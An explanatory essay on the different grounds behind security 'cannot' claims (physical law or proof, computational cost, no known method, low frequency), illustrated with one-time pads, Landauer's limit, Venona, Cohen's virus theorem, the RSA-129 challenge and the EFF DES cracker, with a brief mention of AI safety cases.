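# Kinds of "cannot" claims: physical impossibility, computational infeasibility, no known method and low frequency

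## What a "cannot" claim says and what it can rest on

A "cannot" claim is a statement that some actor will not achieve some result, offered as a reason to treat a system as safe or secure. Banks make such claims about thieves and account records, and AI developers make them about what a malicious user could get a model to do. The ground of a claim is what it rests on: a law of nature or a mathematical proof, a need for more resources than the actor has, the lack of any known method, or a judgement that the event will almost never happen.

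### One stolen file

Suppose a thief copies an encrypted file from a laptop. The owner had encrypted it with a cipher, a procedure that turns a readable message into scrambled text (the ciphertext) and back again. A key, in practice a long secret number, controls the procedure. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a key as something that lets whoever has it reverse the operation, while anyone without it cannot. If the police ask whether the thief can read the file and the owner says no, that answer could mean at least four things.

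If the owner used a one-time pad, the ciphertext holds no information about the message beyond its length. *One-Time Pads and Vernam's "Cipher Printing Telegraph Systems" Paper* (2009) describes the one-time pad as "the only cipher that is mathematically unbreakable". The letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25. The key is a string of truly random numbers in the same range, as long as the message, and encryption adds each key number to the matching letter, starting again from 0 after 25. With the key 7, 19, 11, 4, the message DAWN becomes KTHR. But the key 7, 25, 15, 7 turns DUSK into KTHR too, and every other string of four letters also has a key that does this. All keys are equally likely, so a thief who holds KTHR learns nothing from it about the four letters, even with a faster computer. Claude Shannon set out the mathematical theory of such systems in *Communication Theory of Secrecy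 Systems* (1949).

A one-time pad needs a key as long as everything it protects, so the owner more likely used a cipher with a short key. AES-128, a NIST standard, has a key of 128 bits, meaning 128 zeros and ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so ten bits give 1,024, twenty bits about a million, and 128 bits about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion machines, each trying a trillion keys a second, would need some 11 billion years to try them all. So the owner may mean that the search takes more computation than the thief can manage. Cryptographers measure this work on a doubling scale. In NIST's online glossary, a system has a *security strength* of S bits if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations. Breaking a system with a strength of 128 bits therefore takes about 2^64 times as many operations as breaking one with a strength of 64 bits, not twice as many.

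That calculation assumes the thief uses the simplest attack, which is to try every key. AES is a published sequence of steps, and a mathematician might find some structure in it that lets a thief skip most of the keys. If the owner replies that nobody knows such a shortcut, that is a different kind of claim. It is about the current state of human knowledge, and the number of keys doesn't support it.

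Or suppose that a six-digit code unlocks the key, and that the laptop erases the key after ten wrong codes. The thief now has an easy and well-known method, which is to guess. Ten random guesses succeed in one of every 100,000 thefts on average, so the owner's "cannot" means only that this thief is very unlikely to guess the code.

The owner might believe all four answers equally firmly on the day of the theft, but some could stop being true much sooner than others. The thief still has the copy. A one-time pad will protect it as well in fifty years as it does now, but someone could find a shortcut for breaking some other cipher next month.

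### The four grounds written out

It helps to write each ground as a full sentence, because the differences lie in small words such as "no", "every" and "known".

| Ground | The claim in full | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law or proof | No method exists. | None of B, K, t or p; only whether the premises hold |
| Cost | Every known method costs more than budget B. | B |
| No known technique | Nobody in group K knows a method at time t. | K and t |
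| Judged frequency | The event occurs at a rate below p. | p |

B is the attacker budget, meaning the computing, money, time and access that the claim assumes an attacker has. K might be published researchers, the staff of one company, or everyone alive. The rate p needs a unit, because one in a million per attempt and one in a million per year are different rates when someone makes a thousand attempts a day.

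A "cannot" claim that rests on a physical law or a proof covers all methods, including those nobody has thought of, but it depends on its premises. For example, the security proof for the one-time pad assumes that the key is random, kept secret and used only once. If the owner reuses the pad, the proof is still valid but no longer applies.

People tend to drop the word "known" from the cost claim. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* (1995) defines computational security by the number of operations that the best algorithm for breaking a system needs. Strictly, "best" covers every possible algorithm, but an engineer can only estimate the operations needed by the best known attack, and a more efficient one may exist. A cost claim therefore depends on K and t as well as B, though only B is stated. It can fail because attackers gain resources or because somebody finds a more efficient attack. Barker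 and Barker likewise say that an algorithm or key length may stop offering adequate security because of improvements in computing or in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers.

The owner of the stolen AES file means that nobody knows a method that takes less than B. The limit is needed because everyone knows one method, which is to try all the keys. This claim combines the two grounds, but they don't always occur together. If a team of testers tries for a month to make a machine do something and finds no way, there is no known attack to compare with B, and the claim rests on K and t alone.

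Claims about K and t can also stay true after they stop being useful. "No academic cryptographer knew a shortcut in 2020" remains true even if an intelligence agency had one at the time or a student published one in 2021. The file's owner wanted to know whether the thief would read the file, but the claim only describes what other people knew. Using it to answer the owner's question takes a further argument that K includes everyone who matters and that t is recent enough.

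Judged frequency concerns how often an event happens over some population of attempts, hours or years, whereas the other three concern methods. The rate may be low even when a well-known, inexpensive method exists, because few people try it or because it seldom works. The rate can also jump without any new discovery if more people start trying.

### What "can" holds fixed

*The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis, 1976) argues that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts, often loosely. An ape can't speak Finnish because its larynx and nervous system rule it out. Lewis could speak Finnish relative to the facts about his own larynx and nervous system, but not relative to a larger set of facts that included his never having learned the language. Both claims about Lewis are true, and a contradiction arises only if someone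 changes the set of facts partway through the argument.

A few years of classes would have removed Lewis's obstacle but not the ape's. "The thief cannot read the file" is ambiguous in the same way. Given the thief's current laptop and knowledge, the claim may be true of almost any cipher. Given only the limits set by mathematics, it is true of the one-time pad but false of a long message under AES-128, because a search through all the keys would eventually find the right one.

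Lewis's account needs a repair, because a "cannot" claim rests not only on the facts held fixed but also on premises that connect those facts to failure. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes Lewis to mean logical compatibility and points out that the Finnish example then fails, since nothing in logic prevents a person who has never studied Finnish from speaking it. Nor does compatibility with just any fact give an ability. Garrett's speaking Finnish is compatible with who is President, but it would be absurd to conclude that he can speak it relative to that fact. The same objection applies to the file, because the thief's owning one laptop is logically compatible with the thief's typing in the right 128-bit key at the first try. To get from "one laptop" to "cannot", the owner needs premises about how fast laptops run, how many keys there are and how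 small a chance is small enough to ignore.

Garrett also reports an objection from the philosopher James Van Cleve. If a man threatened by a crocodile can escape relative to some facts but not others, then on Lewis's view there is no answer to whether he can escape independent of which facts are held fixed. This may be a serious problem for metaphysics, but it is much less serious for security, because the purpose of a security claim limits the facts to hold fixed to those the attacker has no way to change. A thief's ignorance of cryptography is a poor choice, because the thief can read a book or hire somebody.

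Lewis also separated inability from bad luck. In the paper, Tim travels back to 1920 to shoot his grandfather, and in 1921 he lies in wait with a good rifle, long practice and an easy target twenty yards away. The grandfather in fact lived until 1957, so Tim fails, but for some commonplace reason such as a sudden noise. By ordinary standards he was able to do it, and, as Lewis put it, "lack of luck is not a temporary lack of ability". Garrett, who thinks Lewis himself sometimes slid from "won't" to "can't", gives a simpler example in which a garden gate stood open all day on 1 May 1921 and Tim walked past it. It follows that nobody closed the gate that day, but not that Tim was unable to close it.

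As with the open gate, a record of no successful break-ins is evidence about how often break-ins succeed. It can support a judged frequency, but on its own it doesn't show whether anybody was able to break in and didn't bother. Strictly, claims of judged frequency are "almost certainly won't" claims that people phrase with "cannot". The thief with ten guesses, for example, can open the laptop in the ordinary sense of "can", but almost certainly won't.

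### Threat models

Security engineers use a threat model to state which facts they hold fixed. A threat model is a written description of the attacker a system has to withstand, including what the attacker wants, knows, owns and can reach. It sets a value for B, and usually for some part of K. The traditional advice is to make generous assumptions about the attacker. In *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, a set of university lecture notes, Reyzin tells students to assume that an eavesdropper knows as much as possible. The notes trace the rule to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who suggested in 1883 that the key is all one can hope to keep secret, so designers should treat the cipher itself as public. A claim that holds under this assumption doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance of the design.

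Some threat models define the budget B only by comparison. NIST used to grade algorithms purely by bits of strength, but advances in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers cast doubt on using a single number. Barker and Barker now also sort algorithms into categories, the lowest of which is secure against an attacker "presumed to lack the resources" to search the keys of a 128-bit cipher. That budget is an assumption about the world that no theorem proves.

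### Hash functions, public keys and signatures

Hash functions also come up often in "cannot" claims. A hash function takes an input of any length and produces an output of fixed length, 256 bits for the common SHA-256, which serves as a fingerprint of the input. Barker and Barker require that it be infeasible to find an input with a given fingerprint, or to find any two inputs that share one (a collision). Collisions exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs, so the claim "nobody can find a collision" can't rest on there being none. The simplest way to look for one is to hash random inputs until two outputs match. Among 2^128 outputs there are about 2^255 pairs, each with a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so a match becomes reasonably likely at around 2^128 hashes. A 256-bit hash function therefore gets a rating of only 128 bits against collisions.

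In public-key cryptography, each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a linked private key. Others encrypt messages to the user with the public key, and only the private key can decrypt them. The user can also compute a digital signature from a message with the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. Both uses depend on others being unable to work out the private key from the public one. Barker and Barker state without qualification that "knowledge of the public key cannot be used to determine the private key".

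The guideline's "cannot" about private keys differs from the one-time pad's, because a public key contains enough information to determine a working private key. A thief with unlimited computing could try candidates and test each against the public key. In RSA, the best-known public-key system, anyone who can split a certain large number into its prime factors has the private key. Known factoring methods are so much better than blind search that the guideline rates a 2,048-bit RSA number at 112 bits of strength. A boxed note a few pages before the "cannot" warns that Shor's algorithm, a factoring method for quantum computers, is projected to defeat RSA once suitable machines exist. The sentence about private keys therefore means that finding one would take too much computing for an attacker who has no quantum computer and uses the methods known today. Lewis remarked that the many near-synonyms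 for "can" don't each correspond to a fixed set of facts, and the same is true of the guideline's vocabulary, where "cannot", "not feasible" and "fundamentally difficult" all mean much the same thing.

### Safety cases

Outside cryptography, B, K, t and p would ideally be spelled out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a top-level claim ("this signalling system is safe for trains on this line") into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test result, a calculation or a proof to support it. A reader can then check what evidence supports each "cannot" and what that evidence assumes. AI developers have adopted safety cases, in which an inability argument is an argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause the harm in question.

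## Claims that rest on physical law or mathematical proof

A claim based on a physical law or a mathematical proof is in theory the strongest kind of "cannot" claim, because it covers every method. It usually goes wrong when someone draws a wider conclusion from a sound law than the law supports. A famous example from cryptography is the argument that nobody will ever search all the keys of a 256-bit cipher because no energy source could power the search.

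### Landauer's limit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the physicist Rolf Landauer concluded that a computer must lose some energy as heat when it resets a bit. Suppose a device stores a bit as the position of a particle in one of two wells, left for 0 and right for 1, and the computer has to reset the bit to 1. If an engineer knows the particle is on the left, they can push it over the barrier and recover the energy as it rolls down the other side. If they know it is already on the right, they don't need to do anything. But a computer uses the same procedure whatever the bit holds, and no single frictionless procedure can reset the bit from both positions. Run in reverse, such a procedure would have to take a particle at rest on the right to two different places, and mechanics allows only one outcome from a given start.

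The amount follows from the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of a closed system never falls. Entropy here is k ln W, where W is the number of states the system might be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The reset takes the bit from two possible states to one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. The surroundings have to make up for this, and at temperature T that means at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 K, about room temperature:

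kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit.

Landauer pointed out that the argument gives a minimum for the heat released but doesn't guarantee that anyone can reach it. Practical devices gave off many orders of magnitude more heat.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier applied a limit of this kind to key search in the textbook *Applied Cryptography* (1996). Schneier (2009) reprinted the passage in *The Doghouse* to mock Crypteto, whose makers advertised a 49,152-bit key. The argument covers only the energy needed to count through the keys and leaves out the work of testing them. At 300 K, with one erased bit per key, counting through 2^256 keys takes about 3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the count would use its entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years.

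Schneier's own version used assumptions more favorable to the attacker. It assumed the computer ran at 3.2 K, the book's figure for the background temperature of space, because running it any colder would take extra energy for a heat pump. At that temperature, one year of the Sun's output would be enough to run a 187-bit counter through all its values, and 32 years of output would be enough for a 192-bit counter. The energy from a typical supernova, excluding neutrinos, would be enough for a 219-bit counter.

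Landauer's limit does not rule out a search of shorter, 128-bit keys. Counting through 2^128 keys at 300 K takes a minimum of about 10^18 joules. Spread over a year, that is 31 gigawatts, roughly the output of thirty large nuclear reactors and far less than a big country generates. In 2001 a member of a cryptography mailing list nonetheless cited Schneier's chapter as showing that computers as we understand them cannot search 128-bit keys. Schneier, replying to a reader in 2009, also called such searches on ordinary computers "impossible". They may well be out of reach, but the reason would be the energy and computation required in practice rather than physical law, since real machines use vastly more energy than the minimum and testing a key takes many operations.

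### What the limit leaves open

Another cryptographer replied to the mailing-list post. In *septillion operations per second*, Goldberg (2001) wrote that Schneier's explanation was incorrect for any key length because it overlooked reversible computing.

Schneier had assumed that the computer uses kT of energy every time it sets or clears a bit. Landauer (1994), in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, described the idea that every logic step uses about kT as a mistake of the 1950s. Only discarding information has an unavoidable energy requirement, and counting doesn't discard any. Every value of a counter has exactly one predecessor, so a machine can always undo the step from one value to the next. Ordinary counters give off heat because their circuits overwrite stored bits, which counting doesn't require.

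In 1961 Landauer had assumed that any useful computer would have to overwrite things. A machine that kept everything would fill up with leftovers, and clearing them out would cost as much as the erasures it had avoided. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, proved that this was wrong. Bennett's machine works in three stages:

1. It runs the computation forwards and keeps a record of every step.
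2. It copies the answer onto blank storage, which destroys nothing.
3. It runs the computation backwards, which clears the record and leaves only the input and the copied answer.

The process takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computation and needs a lot of temporary storage. A key search could run the same way. The machine would try a key, write it down if it worked, undo the trial and move on to the next. It would erase almost nothing, so Landauer's limit would set no meaningful minimum on the energy the search needs, however many keys there are.

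Nobody has built a reversible computer on anything like this scale, and a reversible search would still have to take all its steps. A trillion trillion machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about 4 × 10^33 years to get through 2^256 keys. It is still reasonable to believe that nobody will do it, but the reason is now the enormous number of machines and amount of time required, rather than a law of physics.

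In a 1994 paper, Landauer wrote that most of the early, plausible conjectures about the physical limits of computing had turned out to be wrong, and called one of the 1961 assumptions "quite incorrect". Landauer neither believed nor understood reversible computing when Bennett first explained it in 1971, and took some months to accept it. The second law of thermodynamics still held, but people had derived incorrect limits from it by assuming that the method they had in mind was the only one. For instance, physicists had argued that measuring a molecule's position must use up energy, because seeing it takes a photon and the photon's energy is lost. Landauer responded by asking "why should we believe that the suggested method represents an optimum?", a question that can also be asked about counting through keys.

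The argument also assumes that a searcher has to try the keys one at a time, which a quantum computer would not have to do. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method published in 1996, finds one key among N in about √N steps, so a 256-bit key takes about 2^128. Quantum steps are also reversible, and even if each one erased a bit, the search would use the same 10^18 joules as the smaller calculation. A reader told Schneier that such a search was no harder to imagine than an ordinary search of 128-bit keys. Schneier agreed, and called both impossible. There are strong practical reasons, unrelated to Landauer's limit, to doubt that anyone will manage it. The steps have to follow one another, so at a billion a second they would take about 10^22 years, and a million quantum computers sharing the work would be only a thousand times faster than one.

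In practice, shortcuts around the search matter far more than exotic hardware. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter using a scrambled alphabet, has 26! possible keys, or about 2^88. Using three scrambled alphabets in turn raises the number to about 2^265, more than AES has with its longest key. No machine that erases a bit per key will ever count through them all. Yet someone with a pencil and a long enough message can break this cipher by writing out every third letter, counting how often each symbol occurs, and matching the most common symbols to E, T and A. Schneier wrote in the same post that cryptanalysis consists of looking for such shortcuts. Crypteto's 49,152-bit key therefore couldn't show that Crypteto was secure.

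Landauer's limit supports only the narrow claim that nobody will count through 2^256 keys on a machine that erases a bit for each key. It does not show that nobody will read a stolen encrypted file, which is the assurance the file's owner wants.

### Shannon's proof

The security proof for the one-time pad is about reading the file, and it holds for every method of attack. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon gave the enemy unlimited time and manpower, and full knowledge of the system except for the key. Before intercepting anything, the enemy gives each possible message M some probability P(M). After seeing the ciphertext E, the enemy can revise this to P(M | E), the probability of M given E. A system has *perfect secrecy* if the two are equal for every message and every ciphertext, whatever probabilities the enemy started with. By Bayes' rule,

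P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) / P(E).

The two probabilities are therefore equal whenever P(E | M) = P(E), meaning every message is equally likely to produce the ciphertext E. P(E | M) is the total probability of the keys that turn M into E, so a designer can check the condition by adding up the probabilities of those keys.

Shannon's smallest example has two messages and two keys:

| Message | Ciphertext under key A | Ciphertext under key B |
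| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | 0 | 1 |
| no | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the sender picks key A or key B by tossing a fair coin, and the enemy is already 90% sure that the answer is "yes". The enemy intercepts a 0, which means "yes" under key A and "no" under key B. The first case had probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the second had probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability of "yes" is now 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), which is still 90%. The enemy learns nothing about the answer from the 0, so a better computer or a cleverer mathematician wouldn't help.

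Perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as messages. Under any one key, different messages must give different ciphertexts, or the receiver couldn't decrypt them, so there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. For perfect secrecy, every message must be able to produce all of those ciphertexts, and a given message needs a different key for each one. A cipher with a short key therefore cannot have perfect secrecy for long messages, and the one-time pad is inconvenient to use because its key must be as long as the message.

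The proof assumes the familiar rules for using a pad, and the table shows what happens without them. If the coin is biased and picks key A 80% of the time, an enemy who initially gave "yes" a 50% chance will give it an 80% chance after seeing a 0. If the sender uses one key for two answers, the enemy can tell whether the answers were the same by checking whether the two digits match. This is possible because two yes-or-no answers make four possible messages, but one coin toss provides only two keys.

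Even when every premise holds, Shannon's theorem guarantees only secrecy. An enemy who changes the encrypted digit in transit, from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, reverses the answer under either key without learning anything. A pad also doesn't hide that somebody sent a message. Shannon suggested hiding this by sending an encrypted blank message whenever there was no real one to send.

### Venona

The best-known failure of a one-time pad began when the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicate pages of key. During the Second World War, Soviet spies in the United States reported to Moscow by commercial telegraph, and the US Army kept copies. A clerk encrypted each cable by replacing words and phrases with four-digit numbers from a codebook, then adding random digits from a one-time pad. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) includes an account by Cecil Phillips, one of the codebreakers, who wrote that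 the centre printed more than 35,000 pages of key twice over a few months in early 1942 and bound the duplicates into separate pads. Phillips gave the reason as unknown. Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a short history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), attributes the duplication to the pressure of the German advance on Moscow.

A duplicate page of key digits lets an eavesdropper remove the key by subtraction. Suppose one clerk encrypts the code number 3814 with the key digits 5692. Adding digit by digit, without carrying, gives 8406. A second clerk, with a copy of the same page, encrypts 7209 and gets 2891. Anyone holding both telegrams can subtract 2891 from 8406 digit by digit, without borrowing, and get 6615. Subtracting 7209 from 3814 in the same way also gives 6615, because the key is the same in both telegrams and cancels. The eavesdropper now has the difference between the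 two code numbers. An analyst who guesses one of them immediately gets the other and can see whether it fits the surrounding text.

The work was still extremely hard. Lieutenant Richard Hallock found the first signs of duplicate key in telegrams about trade in October 1943. By 1946, the linguist Meredith Gardner was reading parts of KGB messages after reconstructing a codebook that nobody on the American side had seen. In December 1946, he broke a message listing leading scientists on the atomic bomb project.

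The share of messages the codebreakers could read varied with the duplication. According to NSA's *Venona Story*, they could read 1.8% of the 1942 messages from the KGB's New York office to Moscow, 15% of those from 1943 and 49% of those from 1944. NSA attributes the increase to duplicate pages, which few messages used in 1942 and many more used later. But the messages from 1942 and 1943 also used a more difficult codebook, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of duplication. The gaps inside the translations are better evidence. NSA's translators marked some passages "unrecovered", meaning that more material might have solved them, and others "unrecoverable", because the Soviet misuse of the pads had not affected them. The unrecoverable passages stayed unread throughout the project's 37 years, as Shannon's theorem implies for messages that meet its premises.

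Two American beliefs about the limits of codebreaking also proved wrong. Before February 1943 the Army made no serious attempt on the cables because it thought the system was unbreakable, which would have been true if the pads had been made properly. After the duplicates turned up, the general opinion was that two messages in the same key weren't enough to work with. No theorem supported that opinion, and there was no known method only until the codebreakers invented one.

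### Proofs that no program can do something

Computer science has impossibility proofs that cover every program anyone could write. The original example concerns the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose one could, and call it HALTS. We could then write a program, C, that runs HALTS on C itself and does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "stops", C runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", C stops. HALTS is wrong about C either way, so it can't exist.

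Fred Cohen used the same argument to show that no detector can identify computer viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs, without ever making a mistake. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposed that such a detector, D, existed and described a program that runs D on itself. If D classifies the program as a virus, it does nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D classifies it as not a virus, it infects other programs. D is wrong in both cases. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) reported the "infeasibility of viral defense in large classes of systems".

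Cohen's result can also be derived from Turing's. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) takes an arbitrary program P, redirects anything it writes to temporary copies of files so that it can't infect anything, and adds an instruction at the end to infect a real file. The combined program is a virus if and only if P stops, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. Evans notes that similar arguments work for almost any interesting program behaviour somebody might want to detect.

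Cohen proved that every virus detector makes a mistake about at least one program, but antivirus software can still be useful. The proof doesn't establish how many mistakes a detector will make, or that anybody will ever meet one outside a textbook. A detector could in principle be right about every program now in use and fail only on a program contrived to consult it. Cohen recognised this, and wrote that any particular virus can be caught by some detection scheme. If a virus always begins with the line 1234567, a scanner can look for that line. The virus writer can then change the line, so the contest goes on, and the theorem doesn't determine who will be ahead at any given time.

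The theorem also allows detectors that make only one kind of mistake. A detector that labels every program a virus never misses one, but it is useless. A more practical example is a phone that runs only programs from an approved list, which blocks many harmless programs but avoids the need to decide hard cases. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses in exchange for catching many others.

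Turing's proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A real computer has a finite number of states, so, as Evans points out, anyone could in theory find out whether a program will stop by running it for as many steps as there are states. If it hasn't stopped by then, it has repeated a state and never will. A machine with only 32 bytes of memory can have 2^256 states, which is the number of keys in the calculation about the Sun. For real computers, then, the problem is solvable in principle but would take an infeasible amount of computation.

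A proof that no program can break every key of a certain cipher would be little use to someone protecting a file, because a thief's program could still break all but one key in a million. Shannon's proof is much more useful because it covers every intercepted ciphertext, not just the hardest one to break.

### Checking a claim of this kind

Checking a claim of this type starts with identifying the law or theorem that supports it. Often there isn't one. Ernest Rutherford, for example, was a great physicist, but when he dismissed atomic power in 1933 he named no law that ruled it out. The next step is to list the premises, including exactly what the law or theorem forbids, and check the real system against each of them. The same procedure applies to a cipher and to an accident that a nuclear regulator accepts as physically impossible.

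Schneier quotes a 1990s advertisement for a "statistically unbreakable 4096 bit key". The wording suggests a mathematical proof, and the obvious candidate is Shannon's proof of perfect secrecy. That proof requires a random, secret key that is at least as long as everything it protects and is never reused. A 4,096-bit key is only 512 bytes, so a single page of text would use it up, and the proof doesn't cover using it to encrypt a hard disk. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, rules out a machine that erases a bit for each of the 2^4096 keys, but it doesn't rule out finding a flaw in the cipher. Without a proof, "unbreakable" could only mean that breaking the product would take too much computation, or that nobody yet knew how to do it.

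Someone also has to be able to do the checking. The Soviet code clerks received their pads in sealed packets and correctly used the pages in order. The duplicate pages were in other pads, often under different page numbers, so a clerk in New York could not compare them.

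## Claims that the cost exceeds the attacker's means

Most encryption in daily use has no proof like Shannon's behind it. Its users rely on cost instead, and a cost claim combines two premises:

- The best known attack costs C.
- No attacker has more than B to spend.

The *margin* is the gap between C and B, counted in doublings:

margin = log2(C / B).

With a margin of 10 bits, the attacker's budget is too small by a factor of about a thousand. With a margin of zero the budget is just enough for the attack, and with a negative margin it is more than enough. C and B must be measured in the same unit. Computing steps are a good choice because C then changes only when somebody finds a better method. B covers chip speeds, prices and anything else that affects how many steps an attacker can take.

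### A worked margin

According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), NIST rates 2,048-bit RSA at 112 bits because the general number field sieve, the best known factoring method for ordinary computers, needs roughly 2^112 operations to break it. Suppose a machine does a trillion operations a second and costs $1,000 a year to run. It would do about 3.2 × 10^19 operations a year, so the attack would take 1.6 × 10^14 machine-years and cost $1.6 × 10^17, more than a thousand times the world's yearly economic output.

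| Attacker's money | Machine-years it buys | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 37 bits |
| $10 billion | 10 million | 24 bits |

The richer attacker has ten thousand times as much money, which reduces the margin by only 13 bits. Halving the price of computing would reduce both attackers' margins by one bit, and a new method that needs a millionth of the work would reduce them by 20 bits. The margin of the first public RSA challenge shrank by far more than 20 bits.

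### The RSA-129 challenge

In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced RSA to the public as a cipher that would take "millions of years to break". In the column, RSA's inventors, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, offered $100 to the first person to decrypt a message they had encrypted using a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. The only known way to decrypt it was to factor the number.

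Gardner also passed on Rivest's estimate that factoring such a number would take 40 quadrillion (4 × 10^16) years. According to the original wording, which Atkins, Graff and colleagues revisited in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, the estimate was for a slightly easier, 125-digit number. It assumed the best algorithm known and an imaginary machine that could multiply two numbers of that size and take the remainder every nanosecond, which comes to 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications in 40 quadrillion years. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* describes the estimate as the time needed "with the technology of the day", but Rivest's assumptions were much more generous to the attacker. Rivest couldn't remember where the figure came from. Atkins and colleagues suspected that it came from an algorithm called Pollard's rho method, with one zero too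 many, in which case it should have been 4 quadrillion years.

Atkins and colleagues eventually won the $100 using the quadratic sieve, a factoring method from the early 1980s, which searches for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target N. N then divides (x − y)(x + y), and x − y has a good chance of sharing a factor with N.

Here is a small example with N = 1817. Dividing 43² by 1817 leaves 32, and dividing 47² leaves 392. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 12,544, which is 112². Multiplying 43 by 47 and dividing by 1817 leaves 204. So 204² and 112² leave the same remainder when divided by 1817, and 204 − 112 = 92 shares the factor 23 with 1817, which is 23 × 79.

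For a 129-digit number, most of the work is collecting millions of useful remainders like 32 and 392. Separate computers can look for them independently, so the job suits volunteers. In August 1993 the team asked for help on mailing lists and newsgroups. About 600 people joined, using more than 1,600 machines that ranged from slow PCs to Cray supercomputers, and one company ran the program on a couple of fax machines. The volunteers produced about 80% of the data, and several massively parallel MasPar computers produced the rest.

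Collecting the data took just under 220 days. A MasPar computer then spent 45 hours looking for combinations that made squares. Each combination had an even chance of being useful. The first three failed, and on 2 April 1994 the fourth gave a 64-digit prime and a 65-digit prime. The message read "the magic words are squeamish ossifrage".

The team put the total work at 4,000 to 6,000 MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is a year of computing at a million instructions per second. Willamette University's *Factoring Challenge Conquered*, a participant's account, compares the work to about 750 ten-MIPS computers running for eight months, which is 5,000 MIPS-years.

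### Why the estimate failed

Faster computers can't be the explanation, because the hypothetical machine in Rivest's estimate was still far ahead of anything available in 1994. Atkins and colleagues rated it at about 3 million MIPS. A Sparc 10, a good workstation of the time, ran at 35. The whole pool of volunteers' computers and MasPars averaged about 8,300 MIPS, roughly 360 times slower than Rivest's machine.

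Factoring methods had improved. Atkins and colleagues calculated that a newer algorithm, the elliptic curve method, would have a fair chance of finding the factors in two months on Rivest's own machine, 240 quadrillion times faster than the estimate. The quadratic sieve would take less than a day, provided the machine's memory could keep up.

Faster and shared computers affected who could run the sieve. One Sparc 10 would have needed about 120 years, and a 1 MIPS machine, roughly as fast as a 1977 VAX minicomputer, would have needed several thousand.

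| Change | Premise it broke | Approximate effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better algorithms | Cost of the best known attack, C | 64 bits |
| Faster computers, 1 to 35 MIPS | Attacker budget, B | 5 bits |
| Pooling, 120 years to 220 days | Attacker budget, B | 8 bits |

These figures are rough because sieving depends heavily on memory speed, which a MIPS rating doesn't measure. Atkins and colleagues called their own conversion "energetic handwaving". But no reasonable correction would change the order. With Pollard's rho method, the whole pool would have needed more than 10^18 years.

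C had in fact started to collapse long before anybody read the message. Lehigh University's *Factoring method chronology* dates the first of a much faster family of factoring methods to 1975, two years before Gardner's column. In 1978 the inventors' own paper on RSA used a formula for a relative of the quadratic sieve:

L(n) = exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)).

For RSA-129 this gives about 6 × 10^17 steps, or 19 years on Rivest's machine. Atkins and colleagues warn against taking such numbers literally, because the formula omits a correction that nobody knows how to calculate and the 1978 version left out the final stage of the work. Even so, the estimate had fallen by about fifteen orders of magnitude within about a year. Nobody has ever proved that a faster method of breaking RSA is impossible.

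Many people were using 512-bit RSA keys in 1994, and extrapolating from RSA-129 suggested that breaking one with the quadratic sieve would take at least 500,000 MIPS-years. But Atkins and colleagues expected the newer number field sieve to do better, and they thought it best not to make a firm prediction because the 1977 one had turned out so badly.

### The DES cracker

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher adopted in 1977, failed much more predictably. It has a 56-bit key, so there are about 7.2 × 10^16 keys to try. US officials said that governments couldn't decrypt DES messages, or that decrypting one would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, refuted this by building a machine that decrypted a DES message in 56 hours. The project took less than a year and cost less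 than $250,000.

The machine was an ordinary PC connected to a large array of custom chips that only tested keys, at 88 billion a second. It found the right key after trying about a quarter of the possible keys, which was somewhat lucky. The average search would take 4.7 days, so one machine could break roughly 77 keys a year. For an attacker who needs one key a year, that is a margin of about −6 bits. Rambus' *DES Key Search* adds that most of the money went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less.

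The machine tried every key, with no mathematical shortcut. This was the obvious attack in 1977, and it needed just as many steps in 1998. Only the assumption about the attacker's budget had failed, and experts had expected this. EFF said that it had proved what scientists had been arguing for twenty years. Anyone could count the keys and look up the price of chips, but nobody in 1977 could have looked up the running time of the quadratic sieve, which had not yet been invented.

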